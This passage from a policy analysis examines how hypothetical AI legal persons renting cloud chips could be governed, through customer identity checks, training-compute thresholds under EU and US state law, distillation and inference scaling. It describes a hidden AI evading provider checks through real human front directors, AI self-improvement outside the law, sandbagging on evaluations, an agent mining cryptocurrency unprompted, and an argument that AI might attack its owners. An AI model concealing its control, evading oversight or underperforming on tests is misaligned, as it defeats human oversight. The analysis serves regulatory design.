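Where a customer's money comes from and who keeps its profits are also some evidence of who controls it. At $2.60 per chip per hour, Tenant 4's 1,800 chips cost $41 million a year. If the directors receive a fixed fee while the profits buy more compute for the AI, they look more like employees than owners. An ordinary start-up may also pay its managers modest salaries and spend the rest of its money on chips, so this pattern would justify more questions but not a refusal.

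| Check | What it can establish | Main weakness | Would it expose Tenant 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identity for each agent | Which registered AI holds the credential | An AI can stay unregistered or borrow a credential | No |
| Named human who accepts liability | Whom to sue or punish | The human may be a front with no assets | No, unless the human talks |
| Records linking an agent to an account | Which customer of a model vendor ran the agent | Doesn't work if the AI runs on rented chips | Only if its AI uses a vendor's model |
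| Control of the money | Who pays and who keeps the profit | Looks much like an ordinary start-up | Possibly, with an investigation |

### Tenant 4 meets a careful provider

Each of Tenant 4's three providers rents the company 600 chips, which deliver about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP a year. If all three adopted Egan and Heim's scheme, the count at each provider would take more than two and a half years to reach GPT-4's level, so a provider that waited for the threshold would let the AI run unchecked for most of that time. A provider might well check the customer earlier, because a contract worth $13.7 million a year is large enough to involve a sales team and a credit check.

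The company would probably pass the provider's checks. Its incorporation papers are genuine, its directors are real people with clean records, and real people own the shares. If asked about the purpose, it would say that it develops AI services, which may be true. The provider would find no match on any sanctions list.

A more suspicious provider might notice that the directors have never worked in computing, or ask why a company with two employees needs 600 chips. It could also ask whether the company rents elsewhere, but it couldn't check the answer without a system for comparing customers across providers. A clause that applied beyond the direct customer, as the November 2026 rule does, would make Tenant 4's arrangement illegal but no easier to find.

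The most promising approach is probably through the humans involved. Tenant 4 works only if several people keep a secret, and some of them have little to gain from it. Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations, as the United States does for money laundering. A large reward and immunity for the first director to come forward would make it risky for an AI to depend on hired directors. Criminal penalties would make directors more expensive to hire. These measures wouldn't help much if the directors believed in what the AI was doing.

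### Is Tenant 1 too small to check?

Tenant 1, the AI trader, uses about 10^23 FLOP a year on its eight chips. It would need about 200 years to reach Egan and Heim's threshold, so their full check would never apply. The 2024 proposal would have made an American provider verify even a customer this small if it was foreign. Someone would then have to decide what makes an AI foreign, and the obvious test would be which country registered it.

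If a check took an employee two days and cost $1,600, that would be less than 1% of the $182,000 that Tenant 1 spends on rent each year, so cost is not the reason to leave Tenant 1 unchecked. The same check would be far too expensive for someone who rents one chip for four hours, which costs about $10. Providers have many such customers, and hardly any of them are AI systems in disguise.

Egan and Heim suggest a light identity check for every cloud customer and a full one for the largest. A version for AI tenants could ask Tenant 1 only for its registration number, which takes almost no effort to look up, and save questions about funding and purpose for tenants with hundreds of chips. Tenant 1 might welcome the check, since a provider that knew its identity would be less likely to shut it off by mistake.

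The light check would miss an unregistered AI that rents eight chips through an ordinary account. One such AI could hardly train a successor or corner a market. But 1,250 of them would use as many chips as Tenant 3, and the provider could not tell from their separate accounts that they belonged together.

### Privacy, cost and cryptocurrency

The 2024 proposal drew strong privacy objections. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) pointed out that to find foreign customers, providers would have to make American ones prove their status too. Providers would also have to keep foreign customers' addresses, card numbers and access records for long periods. CDT argued that the reports on AI training would break the Stored Communications Act, which prohibits providers from handing over such subscriber details without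 a subpoena or other legal process.

CDT's privacy objection is about names, addresses and payment details. Egan and Heim's scheme collects these too, so their assurance that a provider never has to look at a customer's code or data doesn't answer the objection. The better reply is to limit the checks to a few very large customers and write the reporting duty into a statute that specifies when disclosure is lawful. Checking for hidden AI control would make the privacy problem worse, because the evidence includes a company's internal decisions and finances.

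American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 to comply with rules against financial crime. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, feared in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that complying with the cloud rule would draw money and attention away from work that catches hackers. It doubted that the rule would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts. The same doubt applies to a hidden AI with real directors, since its account would be valid too.

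Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost little, because in 2023 only a handful of models had used as much compute as GPT-4. That much compute, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, now costs about $36 million at $2.60 per chip-hour. Many companies can afford that, so a fixed threshold would cover more customers every year. Egan and Heim called for regular reviews, and regulators could raise the threshold. But a capable AI doesn't become less of a concern because other customers have started renting more chips.

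Rules for cloud providers could also burden small firms. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the department that its proposal had fatal flaws and would harm a wide range of businesses. The proposal covered companies that rent out storage and ordinary servers as well as those with AI chips. Limiting the rule to providers with at least several hundred advanced chips would exempt most web hosts, and a company with that many chips can usually afford a compliance officer. The rule would still have to cover newer firms such as CoreWeave, which has become one of the largest providers since Egan and Heim left it out of their examples of affected companies (Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle).

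Providers could also share some of this work. IST preferred the part of the proposal that would exempt providers with good programmes against abuse, especially if they worked together. Kelly and Saade, in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, recommend a consortium that uses federated learning, in which each company trains a common detection model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model. This could help against hackers, who leave traces of their attacks, but a hidden AI that paid its bills and attacked nobody would leave much less to detect.

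Cryptocurrency makes payment a weaker check on who the customer is. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that ordinary money passes through banks, which can identify the holder and freeze the account, while cryptocurrency moves between addresses that carry no names. It can be hard to tell whether a human or an AI controls an address. An agent might also fund itself. Marino and Juels cite Alibaba researchers who found that an agent they were developing had begun to mine cryptocurrency without instructions.

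Issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency, can often freeze the coins, though criminals still use them heavily. Regulators have concentrated on the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, goods or services, and a cloud provider that accepts it is one of these. A legislature could therefore require providers to take cryptocurrency only from wallets whose holder a regulated company has identified. The rule would bind only domestic providers, so an AI that wanted to pay anonymously would have to find a provider in a country without it. A tenant that needs only eight chips would probably find many.

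## What would a limit on training runs prevent?

Tenant 4, the company that rents chips for a hidden AI, can pass an identity check because its directors are real people. A training-run limit doesn't depend on knowing who the customer is, because it takes effect when any single training run passes a stated number of FLOP. Of the purposes an ownership ban might have, the limit is most useful for stopping an AI from building a stronger successor, because developers have made their models more capable largely by using more compute to train them. It does little to stop an AI from making more copies of itself or growing rich. For example, Tenant 2, the AI business, would never trigger the limit by serving customers.

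### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest threshold. As of 27 July 2026, the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and the Act classes such models as carrying systemic risk. The Commission uses a much lower number, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. It also considers whether the model can generate language, images or video and do a wide range of tasks, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

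Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of containment.

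California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing one, the developer must publish a report on its intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

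New York copied most of this, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, in the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would also apply only above that threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

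None of these thresholds bans training a model. New York's original version came closest by prohibiting large developers from releasing a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The legislature removed that prohibition in March 2026, along with a requirement for annual independent audits, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The remaining restriction is a filing requirement, under which a large developer must give the regulator the names of its owners and contacts, and pay its share of the regulator's costs, before developing a frontier model in the state.

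### How soon each tenant would reach them

At the speed assumed for the four tenants, a chip delivers about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The table gives the time each tenant would need if it used all its chips for one training run. It also includes a tenant with 750 chips, the most a customer could use without a licence under a copy of the November 2026 rule on remote access.

| Tenant | Chips | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
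|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1, an AI trader | 8 | 1 year | 99 years | 990 years |
| A tenant just under the licence threshold | 750 | 4 days | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| Tenant 4, a company with human directors | 1,800 in total | 39 hours | 161 days | 4.4 years |
| Tenant 2, an AI business | 2,000 | 35 hours | 145 days | 4 years |
| Tenant 3, an AI developer | 10,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days |

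At $2.60 per chip-hour, the rent is about $181,000 for 10^23 FLOP, $18 million for 10^25 and $181 million for 10^26, regardless of the number of chips. The figure for Tenant 4 assumes that it could join its three clusters into one, which is hard because they are in three countries.

Tenant 3 passes the European threshold on the 29th day, and its 90-day run ends at 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the American threshold. Tenant 2 could pass the European threshold in 145 days if it switched its chips from serving customers to training, but its three-year lease would end before it reached the American one. A cap on chips and a limit on FLOP work well together, because the limit would still apply to a tenant that trained on 750 chips for just over a year.

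### What Tenant 3 would owe

In the European Union, Tenant 3 would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it would. Under the AI Act's recitals, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, developers should know in advance that they will reach the threshold, because training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning. The Commission could then demand tests and fine Tenant 3 for refusing. But the maximum fine for a developer with little revenue is €15 million, and Tenant 3 is already paying about $56 million for the run, so an AI that wanted the successor badly enough could refuse the tests and pay the fine.

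The American laws would require less, even if Tenant 3 kept its chips for 289 days and passed 10^26. California and New York require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, meaning makes it available to others, and Tenant 3 might not share its successor with anyone. Their duty to report on internal use applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York can fine only developers of that size.

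New York's law might not cover an AI that trains a frontier model. The law applies to a "person" who trains such a model, and New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a person as an individual, a company, or some other nongovernmental organisation or group. An AI legal person does not fit easily into any of these categories. If a legislature granted AI systems legal status, it would have to add them to the definitions in laws like this one, or AI systems that train models would have fewer duties than human developers.

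### Proposals for a hard limit

A reporting duty gives the government time to react, but the successor would still exist. Some campaigners therefore want limits that developers may not cross. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global system that would block training runs above a set number of FLOP. They would enforce the rule with tamper-proof FLOP caps on chips, licences that chips need to keep working, and a worldwide chip registry. They concede that the mechanisms that require hardware changes are not ready.

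Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, Tenant 3 would have to stop on day 29 or plan a run a third as large. The cap would prevent the successor it had planned, at least for a time. Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention a threshold of 10^20 FLOP a second for a whole cluster, which would not affect any of the four tenants because reaching that speed takes 100,000 H100s.

The strictest proposal comes from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It suggests making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring, and calls for a ban on AI research. The website argues that a limit set too low would only stop a few people from pursuing interesting projects, while one set too high would kill everyone, so there is no point in trying to find out exactly how many chips are safe.

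That argument supports a low limit but not eight in particular, since it would also support four. It persuades only people who already think that a slightly larger cluster has a real chance of ending the world. The proposal also covers only owned chips, so it would have to be extended to rented ones. Tenant 1 would then be just inside the limit and would need a century to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. Whether eight chips are harmless depends on whether building something dangerous still takes that much compute.

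### Better algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. European negotiators settled the AI Act's rules in December 2023. If the trend has continued for the three years since, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP then would now take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Tenant 3 could do that in a little over a day, and a tenant with 750 chips could do it in 17 days.

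The figure is uncertain, ranging from 7 × 10^22 FLOP with a halving time of 5 months to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP with a halving time of 14 months. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they are dangerous. But even the slowest rate would have made a fixed threshold about six times weaker in three years.

An early example is DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At the speed assumed here, that comes to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold, yet V3 performed about as well as some leading American models on many tests. A speaker quoted by Pinsent Masons concluded that benchmark tests should supplement the FLOP count.

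European governments mostly make the opposite complaint, that the threshold covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pressed the Commission to raise it to spare their own companies some work, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio favoured a revision that would let developers rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year without committing to a change, and the threshold is unchanged in the July text.

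A threshold of 10^25 FLOP can be both too high and too low. As algorithms improve, training a model as capable as the best of 2023 takes far less compute than that, while ordinary commercial models use more because compute has become cheaper. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the legislature's aim. If it wants to watch only the most advanced developers, the threshold should rise as they use more compute. If it fears a fixed ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to produce. When an AI is building a successor, the relevant comparison is between the successor and the AI itself, and neither adjustment accounts for that.

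### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also save compute by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It took a great deal of compute to train the teacher to solve problems, and the student learns from its solutions.

In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose parameters Alibaba had published, and trained it further on 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and used about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold. The resulting model beat o1-preview, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Tenant 1 could do the same training in 52 minutes, or ten thousand times in a year.

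The gain was narrower than those numbers suggest. Muennighoff and colleagues tested mainly mathematics and science questions, the starting model had already been trained with a large amount of compute, and part of the improvement came from making the model think for longer when it answered, which is inference rather than training. A student model also rarely surpasses its teacher by imitation alone, so distillation is more useful for catching up with a stronger AI than for surpassing it. Distillation can go further in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the teacher's answers and the developer can train the student only on the correct ones.

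Commercial developers take distillation seriously. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for training. An AI tenant might not need fraudulent accounts, since it could buy another model's answers openly or produce its own.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered any model that a developer made by distilling a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendments deleted that clause. It would have been difficult to enforce, because a regulator can't tell from a model's FLOP count where its training data came from. But without it, the law doesn't cover a small model with most of a frontier model's abilities.

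### Starting from a finished model

An AI that wants a stronger successor has an advantage over most human developers, because it may already hold its own parameters and so not need to repeat the training that produced them. It can fine-tune them, which means continuing their training briefly on new material, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

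Reinforcement learning can take a little compute or a lot. DeepSeek said that turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons step by step, cost $294,000 and used about 147,000 chip-hours. That is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5% of the compute used to train V3. xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the main training run. Epoch AI estimated the same year that OpenAI had probably used less total compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor. So a developer can build a more capable model without a larger training run.

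The threshold of 10^26 operations in the American laws covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Without that clause, a developer could split one large run into a main run and a "modification" and keep each part under the threshold.

But the clause may not cover an AI that modifies itself. Both state laws define a frontier developer as somebody who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. If a company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train an AI, and the AI then bought its freedom and used 10^24 to improve itself, the AI would probably not count as a frontier developer, because the company did almost all of the training. A regulator could argue, though, that the original run should count towards the AI's total. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to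 check whether the law covers them, which suggests that the answer isn't obvious.

Other rules set a separate threshold for modifications. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If Tenant 3 used all of its 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to improve a model that had originally taken 10^26, it would fall just below the European threshold and just above the proposed Californian one. Neither rule would cover a modification on the scale of R1.

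### Why keep a FLOP threshold

Al Ramiah and colleagues know that a FLOP count is an indirect measure of risk. They defend it because it is objective and because regulators can act on it before a dangerous ability appears, whereas tests of a finished model can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. They considered measures that describe a cluster better, such as how fast its chips exchange data, but judged them too complicated to serve as a clear trigger.

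California's law lists similar considerations for updating its definition of a frontier model. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on updates, considering whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. A FLOP count does well on all three, since a cloud provider can calculate it from its billing records.

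These are good reasons for using a FLOP count to decide whom to look at first, but they don't show that a run below the threshold is safe. California's legislature acknowledged in its law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. A regulator could sensibly require developers to explain themselves when they pass a FLOP threshold, while keeping the power to question those that haven't.

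### What might replace it

The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the Act's threshold as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. But the Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, and on 23 November the panel was still working out the scope of its work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

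Another option is to keep a FLOP threshold but adjust it based on test results. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. If a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP matched the test results of one trained with 10^25, for example, a regulator would divide the threshold by four. They leave open which tests to use, and would add a large safety margin because the science of testing is immature. The AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold and lists better algorithms as a reason to do so. So far the Commission has not changed it, and political pressure in Europe is to raise it.

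Testing the successor before anyone may use it would measure its ability directly. This suits a human company that plans to sell a model, because the company has to submit the model before earning anything from it. It suits Tenant 3 less well, because Tenant 3 would already hold the successor's file by the time anyone could test it. A capable model might also do badly on purpose if it recognised the test.

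The legislature could write the legal rule for AI legal persons without a compute threshold. Salib and Goldstein would forbid an AI to raise its own capabilities without human oversight, however little compute that takes. Under that rule, Tenant 1 would break the law with a 52-minute training run if nobody had approved it. A FLOP threshold would then determine only when a provider has to check on a tenant, and the legislature could set it as low as providers can manage. There is a precedent for a lower threshold where the concern is greater. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

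With a limit of 10^23, providers would have to check Tenant 3 within seven hours and Tenant 2 within two days of its switching to training. Tenant 1 would take a year to reach the limit, so a small self-improvement would still go unnoticed unless the AI reported it. Providers would also have to recognise when a tenant was training, and methods for telling training from inference are still imperfect. A provider that counted all compute, not just training, would check Tenant 2 within its first two days of serving customers.

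### Owners and tenants under the same rule

Unlike an ownership ban, a training-run limit applies to whoever does the training, so Tenant 3 can't avoid it by renting chips. The AI Act applies the same 10^25 FLOP threshold to Google, which mostly owns its chips, and to OpenAI, which mostly rents them. If Tenant 3 bought its 10,000 chips, moved them to another building or returned them after 90 days, its total would still be 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

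Enforcing a limit on training runs is easier when an AI system rents its chips, because the cloud provider has its own record of the run. If the system trains on chips it owns, it may have the only record, unless the chips can count and report their own computation. A ban on ownership would therefore make the limit somewhat easier to enforce, because it would push AI systems onto machines where someone else keeps the records.

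The legislature would also have to decide who is subject to the limit. A limit on everyone would cover Tenant 4 even if nobody discovered the hidden AI, because the company itself is doing the training. But that limit would have to be high enough to leave ordinary companies alone, and at 10^26 FLOP, Tenant 4 would need 4.4 years to reach it. A limit on only AI legal persons could be 10^23 FLOP or lower without burdening human developers, but Tenant 4's directors could then say that a human company is doing the training.

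## What changes when compute is used to run models instead of training them?

A limit on training runs would not affect Tenant 2, the AI business, which spends all its compute on inference. Inference lets an AI run more copies of itself and earn money, two of the worries behind an ownership ban. It is also relevant to the worry about successors, because developers now use a lot of inference to build better models.

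### A job with an end and a job without one

In a training run, thousands of chips each process a different part of the data, combine their results, adjust the model's parameters slightly, and repeat this many thousands of times. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so developers put the chips close together and connect them with very fast cables. The run ends when the developer is satisfied with the model or runs out of money, and it produces a single file of parameters.

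Unlike a training run, inference has no set end, and it is easy to divide among servers. Each question goes to one server, or to a small group if the model is too large for one, and the answer doesn't depend on what other customers asked. A developer can therefore run the same model in data centers on several continents, adding chips at midday and releasing them at night.

Tenant 4, the company that rents 600 chips in each of three countries for a hidden AI, would find it hard to join those clusters for a training run. It would not need to join them for inference, because three small clusters do the same work as one large one. Keeping the sites unlinked would also keep Tenant 4 under the threshold in a copy of the November 2026 rule on remote access.

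Inference can also happen outside data centres. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to regulate inference, points out that developers can compress useful models until they run on consumer hardware, without a cloud provider. An AI legal person that could run on a few gaming computers wouldn't need to rent cloud compute, though it would probably be weaker than a version that needed a server.

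### How developers divide their compute

The best figures come from companies that have gone public or are about to. Tom's Hardware calculated Anthropic's half-year figures from its prospectus. Epoch AI used press reports for Anthropic's full-year figures and stock-market filings for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company and period | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use | Customers' share of compute |
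|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.02 billion | At least $1.20 billion | At most 44% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.38 billion | At least $5.93 billion | At most 27% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $38 million | $142 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $9 million | $183 million | 5% |

Anthropic spent 2.3 times as much on serving customers in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, but its total compute spending grew 3.8 times, so the share spent on serving customers fell. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reflects the common expectation that inference's share will instead rise, and cites a report that inference takes about four times as much compute as training.

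The disagreement is partly about what counts as training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step of a long process in which developers test ideas, generate artificial data and train models they never release. Since research took 79% of MiniMax's compute and 95% of Z.ai's, the final runs must have taken less than half of either company's total. Anthropic's research figure includes its staff's use of Claude, which is inference. Anthropic also says customers wanted more compute than it had, so it might well have served more of them with more chips.

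The world's capacity for inference is growing faster than its compute capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6 times. Each unit of compute could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. If a legislature capped a tenant's chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, and did not update the cap, a tenant at the limit could run almost twice as many agents within a year. A tenant that kept its old chips would gain less, because part of the improvement presumably comes from new designs.

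### Compute as a condition of existence

An AI legal person is only a file on a disk unless a chip is running its parameters. Somebody can run the file again later, but until then the AI can't trade or ask anyone to restart it.

If a legislature noticed that renting defeats its ownership ban and banned renting too, Tenant 1, the AI trader, would need a host company willing to run it on the company's own chips. The host would decide how many hours a day Tenant 1 ran, and whether it ran at all. Tenant 1 could offer a share of its trading profits, but that is a form of rent, and a court that allowed it would defeat the ban. The AI could then lawfully run only because the host wanted it to.

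That is close to the present situation, in which an AI system is its developer's property. Salib and Goldstein think this gives a capable AI a strong reason to attack. An AI would also have few hosts to choose from, since a handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute.

A legislature might try to compensate by giving AI systems a right to be kept running. Salib and Goldstein doubt that rights of this type, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, would keep the peace without contract rights. They argue that such protections are roughly zero-sum. Humans would lose any compute they had to give away, so they would always be tempted to withdraw the right later, and a capable AI would expect them to. In a sale, both sides gain and have a reason to continue.

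This objection is much stronger against a right to run than against a right to be stored. Keeping Tenant 1 running costs about $182,000 a year. Storing a large model's parameters costs about $180 a year at ordinary cloud prices, so humans would have little to gain by breaking a promise to keep the file. Storage would protect an AI from permanent loss, but the AI would still be idle.

Another option is to let every AI legal person rent a small amount, such as eight chips, and restrict only rentals above that. Whether eight chips is a small amount depends on how much work they can do.

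### How many copies run on eight chips?

The estimate so far, one copy of Tenant 1's model for every eight chips, is based on how many times the parameters fit into the chips' memory. But a server uses one set of parameters to carry on many conversations at once, so if a copy means an independent worker with its own task, eight chips can run far more than one copy.

DeepSeek published figures for its service in early 2025. In one day, an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800 chips, produced 168 billion tokens of output. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word. That is about 8,600 tokens per second per server, including the time the servers spent reading what users had sent. Each user received roughly 20 tokens a second, about six times the speed of ordinary speech. At that speed, one server supports about 430 conversations at once.

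A server can handle fewer conversations at once when tasks are long, because it keeps a record of each conversation in its chips' memory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests how well chips run models, reports that long conversations strain this memory so much that operators have to move part of the record to slower storage. The record in DeepSeek's service averaged about 5,000 tokens, but an agent that has worked on a large program for hours may need 100,000.

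DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100s. Storing each parameter in half a byte shrinks the model to 336 gigabytes, though it reduces its accuracy somewhat, and leaves about 300 gigabytes for the agents' records. A record takes about 70 kilobytes per token, so a record of 100,000 tokens takes 7 gigabytes, and the server has room for about 43 agents with records of that length.

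| Tenant | Servers | Short conversations (5,000 tokens) | Long tasks (100,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1, an AI trader | 1 | 430 | 43 |
| Tenant 4, a company with human directors | 225 | 97,000 | 9,700 |
| Tenant 2, an AI business | 250 | 108,000 | 10,800 |
| Tenant 3, if it stopped training | 1,250 | 540,000 | 54,000 |

The short-conversation figures are an upper limit for Tenant 1, because DeepSeek gained efficiency by spreading its model over groups of up to 18 linked servers. The long-task figures could be too low, since moving records to slower storage makes room for more agents. Using a smaller model would also make room for many more agents. Tenant 1 could run dozens of workers on chips that cost it $21 an hour, or about 48 cents per worker per hour on long tasks.

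Salib and Goldstein warn that AIs with a right to reproduce could soon outnumber humans many times over. There weren't enough chips for that at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation. At 43 agents per eight chips, those could run 86 million agents, or about one for every 95 people, if they were used for nothing else. If capacity kept growing 4.6 times a year, there would be one agent per person in about three years. Growth may well slow, but the shortage of chips limits copying only temporarily unless a law preserves it.

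A tenant can use the same chips to get better answers instead of running more workers. Tenant 1 could use all 430 conversations on one question and keep the best result.

### More ability without more training

Using more compute to run a model can improve its answers, mainly by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. If a model solves a hard problem on one attempt in ten, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one correct answer. Software can often pick out that answer in mathematics and programming, but in other subjects the model has to judge its own attempts, and the gain is smaller.

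The experiment that trained the s1 model on 1,000 worked answers also tested longer reasoning. When the researchers made s1 keep reasoning after it would have stopped, its score on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 50% to 57%, which is two more correct answers out of 30.

More recent results are larger. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines its own attempts into new ones. With this technique, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, small enough to run on a laptop, performed about as well as o3-mini, a much larger OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest setting. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

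These comparisons come from benchmarks, where questions have definite answers and many attempts are easy to grade. An AI negotiating a contract can't try the same negotiation 400 times and keep the best result.

Extra inference also has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more compute makes no difference. A model of GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. But plateaus can move. The same article reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, in which performance had not plateaued after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Goemans and colleagues say that reinforcement learning has made newer models better at using long reasoning. Some training is therefore needed first, but it can be cheap, as it was with DeepSeek's R1.

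Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that using more compute for inference makes models more capable, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from inference rather than the new kind of training.

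### What this does to rules built on training compute

In a hypothetical example from Ansari, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length. At $2.60 per chip-hour, the larger training run costs about $181 million and the smaller one $1.8 million. The difference would pay for about 1.8 million answers that each cost an extra $100 of inference, so the trade would suit a tenant that needs fewer answers than that.

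A company with hundreds of millions of users benefits more from the larger training run, because that run reduces the compute needed for every later answer. An AI that wants a few hundred thousand very good answers, perhaps about how to design its successor, would do better with the smaller run. Tenant 2 could complete the smaller run on its rented chips in two weeks, staying well below the European threshold, then spend the rest of its three-year lease on inference.

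Counting inference towards the threshold would create a different problem. Tenant 2 would pass 10^25 FLOP after 145 days of serving customers, although its model would be no more capable than on the first day. The total would mostly measure how popular the model is. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also predicts serious problems with adding training and inference compute together, and suggests that the thresholds might instead expand to cover some systems with less training compute.

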